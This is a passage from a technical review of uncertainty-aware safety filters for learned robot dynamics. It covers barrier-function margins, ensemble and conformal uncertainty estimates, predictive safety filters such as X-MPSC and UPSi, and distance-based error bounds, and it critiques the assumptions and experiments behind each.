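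Several control methods use adaptive variants despite this limitation. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines adaptive conformal prediction with barrier conditions for systems with unknown motion noise that may change over time. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) extends this combination to dynamics learned over repeated episodes, using a fast approximation to a Gaussian process. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines barrier conditions with adaptive intervals based on predicted quantiles.

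*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts the threshold for switching to a learned safe policy. The method compares the learned safety value of the current state with the updated value after the next observation, and adjusts the threshold according to the difference. The guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe, so dangerous actions that the function wrongly rates as safe do not count towards the rate.

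### Values in published methods

Most published filters for learned dynamics use a simpler choice. The table includes methods without a factor, for comparison.

| Method | Source of the margin | Factor | How the designers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Gaussian process | 2 | Nominal quantile |
| Dhiman and colleagues | Gaussian process | 2.33 | Nominal quantile for 99% |
| Ataei and Dhiman | Several neural methods | 0 to 1.28 | Nominal quantiles for 50% to 90% |
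| Luo and Ma | Worst ensemble member | None | Not needed |
| Vignola and colleagues, neural version | Worst of five members | None | Ensemble size checked by experiment |
| Kaypak and colleagues | Each member's predicted noise | 1 | Upper limit on the slope of h |
| CAPSULE | Average predicted noise | Not reported | Named as a confidence factor |

None of these factors comes from held-out errors. The 1 in Kaypak and colleagues' filter is the bound they chose for the Lipschitz constant of h, which they learn with a type of network that enforces such a bound. It isn't a coverage level, but if h is affine with slope 1 and the networks predict normal noise correctly, the margin covers a single step's noise at least 84% of the time. Coverage is higher when several state components are noisy, because the margin adds up all their variances. For their simulated unicycle, it would be between about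 90% and 99%, depending on the direction in which h rises.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble of control-affine networks on a million recorded transitions, then uses it to filter the actions of a reinforcement learner. Its scaling factor, p_δ, is meant to give a confidence of 1 − δ, but the paper reports no value for p_δ or δ. It describes the ensemble as capturing epistemic uncertainty, but the σ in its margin is the average of the members' predicted noise and does not include disagreement between their mean predictions.

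Their formula also subtracts p_δσ from the predicted state before evaluating h. Their tests limit the speed of simulated walking and running robots. If h is the speed limit minus the speed in these tests, p_δσ would have the wrong sign.

CAPSULE averaged fewer violations over five training runs per task than algorithms that limit only the expected cost. Without the value of p_δ or a comparison run with p_δ = 0, readers cannot tell how much the margin contributed.

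### A test of the factor: DADEE

Ataei and Dhiman's 2024 study of DADEE is an early test of several neural uncertainty estimates in the same barrier filter, and they believed it was the first. The study began with a one-dimensional regression problem, where the true function was y = x³/5 − x and the measurements had uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The 513 training points lay between −2.5 and −0.75 and between 0.75 and 2.5. The 1,000 test points ranged from −3 to 3, including the gap between the training intervals.

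The calibration error is the root mean square difference between each nominal coverage, from 0% to 100%, and the share of test points that fell inside the corresponding interval. A perfectly calibrated method would score 0, and intervals that never contained the true value would score about 0.58.

| Method | Overall | Sampled ranges | Outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.474 |
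| SWAG | 0.440 | 0.433 | 0.511 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.371 | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.336 | 0.386 | 0.263 |
| Learned mean and variance | 0.169 | 0.114 | 0.261 |
| DEUP | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| Gaussian process | 0.097 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| DADEE | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.080 |

The deep ensemble did badly even where data were plentiful. Its variance shrank towards zero as the number of training points grew, which is correct for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but the measurement noise remained in the test points. The ensemble had 1,805 parameters, exactly five times the 361 of a single-output network, so its members did not predict a variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' deep ensembles do predict one, so the test does not measure how well their full method works.

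DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), which Ataei and Dhiman used in a modified form, has the opposite strength. It trains one network to predict y and then another to predict the squared errors of the first. This measured the noise well within the sampled ranges but underestimated the uncertainty outside them. DADEE combines DEUP's second network with an anchored ensemble:

σ²(x) = v(x) + (1/(M − 1)) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ\*(x))².

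Here μ\* is the average of the members' predictions μₘ, and v is a network trained on the squared errors of μ\*. The noise term keeps the variance from approaching zero near the data, and disagreement among the members increases it elsewhere. However, v is trained on errors from the same records as the ensemble. If the ensemble overfits those records, its errors on them are too small, which makes v too small as well.

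DADEE's lead over the Gaussian process is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Ataei and Dhiman chose DADEE's two components based on how each performed on this problem, then tested the combination on the same problem. The Gaussian process was slightly better on another measure, a log loss that also rewards narrow intervals (0.465 compared with 0.473).

They also measured how much the predicted variance changed when the input changed slightly. Dropout and SWAG were the most sensitive. Because dropout switches units off at random, a filter's margin could jump between two almost identical states. Keeping the same units off during prediction reduced this effect.

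The second part of the study used a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, which had to circle a couch in a room without hitting the couch or the walls. The robot started with random weights in its dynamics model and retrained the model every 20 steps on up to 10,000 of its latest transitions. It sometimes tried random actions, which the safety filter replaced with the nearest action that satisfied the cone constraint of Dhiman and colleagues, with k set to the normal quantile for a probability p.

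The error rate is the number of failed steps divided by the number of steps at which a barrier condition was active. Without any allowance for uncertainty, it was 0.242. The other results come from 20 trips around the couch:

| Method | p = 0.5 (k = 0) | p = 0.6 (k = 0.25) | p = 0.7 (k = 0.52) | p = 0.8 (k = 0.84) | p = 0.9 (k = 1.28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
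| Anchored ensemble | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| DEUP | 0.217 | 0.087 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| DADEE | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

At p = 0.5 the factor is zero, so none of the four methods had a margin based on its predicted deviation. Their error rates still ranged from 0.044 to 0.217, all below the baseline's 0.242, so the margin alone cannot explain the improvement. A likely cause is that some methods had better mean predictions. The ensembles and dropout average several predictions, whereas DEUP uses a single network for the mean, and its error rate without a margin was close to the baseline's.

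The change along each row is a fairer measure of the margin. Between k = 0 and k = 1.28, the error rate fell by a factor of about 15 for DADEE and the anchored ensemble and 24 for DEUP. For dropout, it fell by a factor of only 2.4 and hardly changed after k = 0.25. This suggests that dropout's predicted deviation was often small where its errors were large, a problem that a moderate increase in k does not solve.

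The difference between DADEE and the anchored ensemble is too small to rank them. DADEE had the lower error rate at p = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the anchored ensemble at 0.6 and 0.7. The nominal probability predicted the error rate poorly. At p = 0.9, a filter whose actions were always exactly at the limit should fail in 10% of steps, but DADEE failed in 0.3%. Ataei and Dhiman describe such results as conservative. The error rate may have been low partly because the actions were not always at the limit.

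The filter also did not always use the stated k. When no action satisfied the constraint, the program first retrained the model on the same data to try to reduce its noise estimate. If that failed, it scaled the predicted uncertainty down until the problem had a solution. This has the same effect as reducing k, and it happens when the model is most uncertain. We cannot tell from the published error rates how often the program did this, so the table lists only the intended factors.

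On a ten-core desktop processor, calculating one action took 0.41 seconds and one round of training took 0.94 seconds. The simulation could pause for both, but a real robot would keep moving during these calculations, although it could train the model on a separate core.

Later work has measured parts of the same problem. Singh measured how large k must be to cover an ensemble's errors, but did not use a filter. Narava and colleagues and Kaypak and colleagues both counted violations with a filter on more varied tasks, but neither group varied the factor or reported how often errors exceeded the margin. Vignola and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of caution by comparing constraints on every model with a constraint on the average, though their method has no k.

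### The cost of a large factor

Error rates alone would always favour the largest k, because a large enough k prevents collisions by keeping the robot still. When the mean prediction is right and the filter is at its limit, each step changes the robot's distance from the wall from x to 0.8x + 0.0071k metres. The robot therefore stops about 3.5k centimetres from the wall, which is 6 cm for k = 1.64, 15 cm for k = 4.36 and 60 cm for k = 17.

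A larger factor also makes the approach slower. Starting half a metre from the wall, the robot needs six steps to come within 20 cm of it with k = 1.64 and ten steps with k = 4.36. With k = 17, it has to back away from its starting position. To pass between two walls, the robot needs a total clearance of 12 cm with k = 1.64, 31 cm with k = 4.36 and 1.2 m with k = 17, so a large k can prevent it from passing through a doorway that is wide enough for it.

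Ataei and Dhiman warn that a robot that overestimates its uncertainty may not go between obstacles that are close together. They consider overestimating clearly preferable to underestimating, but did not report how long the trips around the couch took at each p. In Trakas and colleagues' maze, a margin for the known worst case made the robot only 12% slower, but a designer who has to guess the worst case may slow the robot much more for the same safety.

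If the margin is so large that no action satisfies the condition, safety depends on whatever fallback the designer provided. A large margin can also keep the robot out of unfamiliar areas, where it would collect the data needed to reduce the margin.

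## Keeping the controller where the model is accurate

A margin of k standard deviations fails when the standard deviation is too small relative to the model's error. A filter can instead reject any action on which the networks disagree by more than a fixed limit, even if the action would satisfy the barrier condition with a margin. For this to help, disagreement has to be larger where the model is less accurate, but its size need not match the error. Singh measured disagreement on a four-legged robot and found that it was far too small to match the errors but ranked them well.

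A threshold on disagreement between the networks excludes whole regions, including safe ones. If a robot drifts into a state where the networks disagree too much about every action, it has no permitted action left. Filters with a threshold therefore tend to look several steps ahead and check that the robot can return to states where the networks agree closely enough.

### Filters that plan ahead

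A barrier filter examines one step, and all its foresight is in h. The designer had to work out beforehand from which states the system can no longer avoid trouble. A predictive safety filter does that work while the system runs. It searches for a sequence of N actions u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that minimises

‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²

subject to two conditions. Every predicted state must be acceptable, and the last must lie in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. The filter carries out u₀ and then plans again.

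Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 4 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 8 metres to stop. Its distance to the wall is not a valid barrier function, because at 7 metres the distance is still positive but the car can no longer stop in time. The designer of a barrier filter would have to subtract the braking distance. A predictive filter needs only the rule "do not touch the wall" and a terminal set of states in which the car is stationary. It can find the braking plan if its horizon covers the four seconds of braking. At ten actions a second, that means choosing 40 actions for every decision.

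Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built such a filter, X-MPSC, on an ensemble of five networks. Each network simulates the plan separately and surrounds its predicted path with a tube, a series of ellipsoids that account for the network's predicted noise as it accumulates along the path. All five tubes must stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set, which applies the worst-member rule to the whole plan. The safety argument assumes that the real path stays inside a tube or in the space between tubes.

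Learning starts from 8,000 transitions recorded under a safe but poor controller, less than three minutes of driving at 50 steps a second. After each round, the program takes the convex hull of all states from which it has found a plan, and some rounds later it uses this hull as the new, larger terminal set. The hull can include states between these from which the program never tested a plan.

In four simulated tasks, X-MPSC generally had far fewer constraint violations than five other safe learning algorithms, although one of them did about as well on a drone task. Violations fell by roughly another factor of ten when each network only had to correct a physical model whose parameters were 20% wrong. Both versions used the same rule for the tubes, so errors in the mean predictions probably caused many of the violations.

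The filter failed to find a plan in up to 2% of steps on most tasks and in about 39% in the worst case, a two-joint arm. When it failed, it continued with its previous plan. One decision for a pendulum took 0.6 seconds with 20 units in each hidden layer and 26 seconds with 100, so Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20. Such small networks make it more likely that all five fit the dynamics badly in the same way.

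### The certainty measure in UPSi

X-MPSC accepts a plan on which the networks disagree widely, as long as all of them predict a safe outcome. Frauenknecht and colleagues added a threshold to prevent this. Their filter is called UPSi, for Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter. For one state component, its certainty measure is

certainty = s² / (s² + v),

where s² is the noise variance that the networks predict and v the variance of their mean predictions. The value is near 1 when the disagreement is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. With several components the ratio becomes a matrix, known as the Kalman gain, and the certainty is the average of its diagonal entries. The networks' noise variances enter s² through their harmonic mean, so the networks that predict the least noise count the most.

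UPSi divides the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four, so v is 0.00004 for the five predictions at the wall. If each network predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, s² is 0.000025 and the certainty is 0.38. The certainty rises to 0.91 if each predicts a standard deviation of 0.02.

The certain set contains every pair of state and action whose certainty is at least ξ. Solving for the disagreement gives

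√v ≤ s √((1 − ξ)/ξ),

which is a third of the noise for ξ = 0.9 and about two-thirds for ξ = 0.7. The same five predictions therefore pass a threshold of 0.9 on a noisy floor and fail it on a quiet one. This is reasonable in so far as errors much smaller than the noise do little harm. In a system with almost no noise, though, even a trivial disagreement puts a state outside the certain set.

### Tubes inside the certain set

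Inside the certain set, UPSi treats the mean prediction as exact, so it needs only one tube. The tube starts as a single point, the current state, and its centre follows the mean prediction. At each step the program passes the ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics, enlarges it to make room for the noise, and enlarges it again to cover the error of the linear approximation. In one dimension, the half-width r grows to

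|F| r + √ε s + e,

where F is the slope of the dynamics, √ε the largest possible noise in units of s, and e the largest linearisation error. The disagreement adds nothing.

For the robot at the wall, F is 1 and e is 0. With s = 0.02 and √ε = 2.6, the tube's half-width grows by 5.2 cm at every step and reaches 52 cm after ten, which would rule out most plans near a wall. To limit this growth, the plan can include a feedback controller that steers the robot back towards the centre of the tube. If the controller removes half of any deviation at each step, F falls to 0.5 and the half-width never exceeds 10.4 cm.

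The filter accepts a plan if the whole tube is acceptable, the tube's end lies in the terminal set, and every state and action in the tube belongs to the certain set. UPSi uses a Lipschitz constant of the certainty measure to check the last condition without testing every point. The rule as printed requires that a ball around each planned point lie in the certain set, where the ball's radius is the tube's size times this constant. When the constant is below 1, the ball does not reach the edge of the tube, so the check can miss uncertain states there. Setting the radius to the tube's size would be enough to cover them.

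Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. They also prove that the filter always has a plan available, under further assumptions that include a safe initial controller and tubes that do not grow when the filter replans.

### Where the shared bias goes

The proof assumes that the ensemble's expected next state equals the true one everywhere in the certain set, that no network predicts less noise than there really is, and that the dynamics are smooth, which excludes a foot touching the ground. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that the first assumption typically holds if the networks have enough capacity, and that suitable initial variances can enforce the second. They cite their earlier 2025 study as validation of both.

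The first assumption fails when all the networks share an error, and the certain set cannot exclude such errors because it is defined only from the networks' outputs. Suppose that at the wall all five networks predict a disturbance close to −0.03, with a disagreement of 0.001 and noise of 0.005, while the true disturbance is −0.08. The certainty is 0.96, so the action passes. After one step the tube extends only 1.3 cm to either side of the prediction, but the prediction is off by 5 cm.

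A poor fit can even raise the certainty. On the floor that was sometimes dry and sometimes wet, the disagreement approached zero while the predicted noise rose to 0.05, so the certainty would approach 1 even though every prediction was wrong by 5 cm. But the large noise estimate also widens the tube by 13 cm per step, enough to contain this error.

With the threshold, the method therefore assumes that the networks share no bias in the certain set. The threshold is still useful because it stops the planner from exploiting errors where the networks visibly disagree. A designer can partly test the assumption by averaging the signed prediction errors on held-out transitions in the certain set. An average far from zero would disprove the assumption, but an average near zero would support it only where the transitions were recorded.

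### Experiments with UPSi

The first experiment tested the tubes alone. Frauenknecht and colleagues trained five networks on 30,000 simulated runs of a pole on a cart, and gave the program the true noise limit and Lipschitz constants. They simulated the system 100,000 times, and the tube contained the states at every step. Because the model was highly accurate by design, the experiment confirms the geometry of the tubes but barely tests the certain set.

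The learning experiments used a simplified filter, and the paper acknowledges that the simplifications break the guarantees. The filter checked certainty only along the planned path, used no feedback controller, and penalized constraint violations heavily instead of forbidding them. It also added the variances of successive steps instead of the widths, as if the errors were independent. On the wet floor, the simplified tube reaches 13√n cm after n steps and the unmodelled drift reaches 5n cm, so the robot leaves the tube at the seventh step. The plans in the experiments were longer than that, at 9 to 15 steps.

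The table compares UPSi with X-MPSC over eight training runs per task. The tube's half-width, in predicted standard deviations, serves as k and follows from the published noise limits. The times are ranges of the average solution time across the runs.

| | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Certainty threshold ξ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Tube half-width in UPSi | 1.55 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
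| Steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Seconds per decision, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.68 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Seconds per decision, X-MPSC | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.05 | 4.7–37.2 |

The learner violated fewer constraints with UPSi than with X-MPSC, especially on the cart and the drone, and earned about as much reward as without a filter. UPSi also intervened more often. In tests on the drone, it changed 81% to 100% of actions, depending on the run, while X-MPSC changed at most 39%. Many of UPSi's changes may have been small, since it always picks the nearest action it can certify.

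The comparison is somewhat biased in UPSi's favour. Frauenknecht and colleagues searched for the best settings of their own filter on these tasks but took X-MPSC's settings from its original paper, where the tasks were slightly different. For example, the pole could tilt by only 12° in that paper, rather than 24°. X-MPSC also had no plan for 7.15% of steps on the cart, well above the 2% that Gronauer and colleagues reported. Because the filters differ in their tubes, terminal sets and solvers as well as in the threshold, the results do not show how much the threshold contributed.

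Neither filter is ready for a real drone. Gronauer and colleagues' simulated drone receives 50 observations a second, so a decision that takes ten seconds would arrive 500 observations late.

### Adapting the barrier condition

Kim and colleagues apply a threshold to a different kind of prediction. They know the dynamics but not how strict the barrier condition should be. A strict setting slows the robot down even when it is far from any obstacle, while a loose one lets it approach so fast that the filter may later have no permitted action, because the robot's braking is limited. For a robot controlled through its acceleration, two parameters set the strictness, and their best values depend on the speed and the obstacles nearby.

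Their ensemble of three networks predicts what would happen with a given pair of values. To train it, a simulator places the robot in a random scene, runs the filter with a random pair and records two results: the highest risk during the run, and the time the robot spent moving too slowly towards its goal. The risk depends on b, the slack in the barrier constraint, and is always at least

λ₁ exp(−λ₂ b),

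where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. This expression exceeds λ₁ exactly when b is negative, so a risk of at most λ₁ means that the constraint held throughout the run. Runs that end in a collision or leave the filter without a permitted action get a large penalty instead.

During operation, the controller samples candidate pairs near the one in use and discards those on which the networks disagree too much. It measures disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The divergence is zero if all three predictions are identical. For a single predicted quantity, it is 0.27 if the three means are one predicted standard deviation apart and 0.97 if they are three apart, and it approaches 1.10 as the means move further apart. As in UPSi, the measure depends on the size of the disagreement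 relative to the predicted noise.

For each remaining candidate, the controller uses each of the three networks to calculate the average risk in the worst 5% of cases, which for a normal distribution is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. A candidate passes if the highest of the three values does not exceed λ₁. The controller chooses the candidate with the best predicted progress from those that pass.

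Kim and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction. They recorded the highest divergence along each of 200,000 simulated trajectories per system and chose the value that 95% of these maxima stayed below. A new trajectory of the same kind then has a 95% chance of staying below the threshold. This limits false alarms but not the number of wrong predictions that pass, because the calibration never compares a prediction with an outcome. Three networks that were always wrong in the same way would get a threshold with the same 95% guarantee.

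Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a unicycle, a car, two models of a quadrotor and an aircraft with both rotors and wings. They counted a run as a failure if the robot collided or the filter had no permitted action. The adaptive controller was less cautious than controllers with fixed settings while keeping failures low. It failed less often than both controllers with loose fixed settings and earlier methods that adapt the condition by optimisation or with a learned network. The test scenes gave the networks unfamiliar inputs, because the number and arrangement of obstacles differed from those in training, but they did not test unfamiliar dynamics. If a real car's brakes were weaker than the simulated ones, all three networks would underestimate the risk because they learned from the same simulator.

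### Error bounds that grow with distance from the data

The shared errors that a threshold misses often occur far from the data, and the distance to the data is something a program can calculate without an ensemble. Suppose the unknown part of the dynamics, d, has Lipschitz constant L_d. One recorded value y at a distance ρ from the input x then limits d(x):

y − L_d ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ y + L_d ρ.

If μ(x) is the network's prediction, its error is at most

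b(x) = |y − μ(x)| + L_d ρ.

Every record gives such a bound, and the smallest one applies. If a measurement can be wrong by up to w, b grows by w.

For the car in the bend, the networks agreed on a drift of 3 cm per step at 2 m/s, but the true drift was 4 cm. The fastest record, at 1 m/s, showed a drift of 1 cm, and up to 2 m/s the drift changes by at most 4 cm for each additional m/s. The drift at 2 m/s is therefore at most 1 + 4 = 5 cm, so adding a margin of 2 cm to the prediction is enough. The two-sided bound b would be 6 cm, six times the actual error of 1 cm, because it also protects against a drift towards the inside of the bend.

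In the barrier condition, b takes the place of kσ. For an affine h(x) = p·x + q, the filter of Cheng and colleagues becomes

p·(f(x) + g(x)u + μ) + q − |p|·b ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

with one entry of b for each state component. If L_d is right, the condition holds at the true next state every time and not just with some probability, so forward invariance follows. When d also depends on the action, ρ changes with u, and the margin grows as the action departs from those in the records. For any single record and a prediction that is linear in u, replacing |y − μ| by a linear upper limit leaves a second-order cone constraint. The filter can solve one such problem for each of the nearest records and keep the best action.

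The margin depends on L_d, and data can only give a lower bound on L_d. In the bend, the steepest change in the records was 2 cm per m/s. A designer who used that value would bound the drift at 2 m/s by 3 cm, which is what the networks predicted, and so would add no margin. The estimate and the networks both fail because they rely on the dynamics being no steeper outside the data than inside it.

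Where the disturbance changes abruptly, even the correct constant gives limits too wide to be useful. If the disturbance jumps from −0.01 to −0.09 over one centimetre between carpet and ice, L_d is 8 per metre. Ten centimetres from the nearest record, the limits are then 80 cm on either side of the recorded value, although the disturbance never varies by more than 8 cm. No constant is valid for the floor with unmeasured moisture, because the same input leads to two different results.

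The distance to the nearest recorded transition also grows quickly with the number of variables. A drone with 12 state variables and four actions has 16 inputs. Recording every combination of three values per input would take 43 million transitions, and some inputs would still be two-thirds of a variable's full range away from the nearest record.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, calculate a bound of this kind from the structure of the network. Their method, K-DAREK, passes each input through its own small network. They scale that network's weights to limit its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change, to a chosen value. K-DAREK adds the results and feeds them into splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots, which come from the training data. A classical formula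 limits how far a spline can stray from the true function between knots. Combining this limit with the small networks' Lipschitz constants gives a bound for the whole prediction.

K-DAREK ran about four times faster than an ensemble of spline networks. On real data sets, such as one of property prices, its bounds contained every true value. The bounds of the group's earlier method, DAREK, were also meant to hold without exception, but they missed the true value in up to 8.2% of cases in one comparison. DAREK divided the overall Lipschitz constant among its layers heuristically. Ataei and colleagues also tested K-DAREK with Lipschitz constants that were too small, and its bounds failed more often.

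A bound that rarely fails may still be too loose for a filter. For example, a bound of one metre on the disturbance at the wall would never fail. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case methods can be conservative and hard to scale to many dimensions. In their control experiment, several simulated agents had to avoid one another, and K-DAREK reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%. The rate should have been zero if the Lipschitz constants were correct, the barrier function was valid and a permitted action existed at every step, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in some runs.
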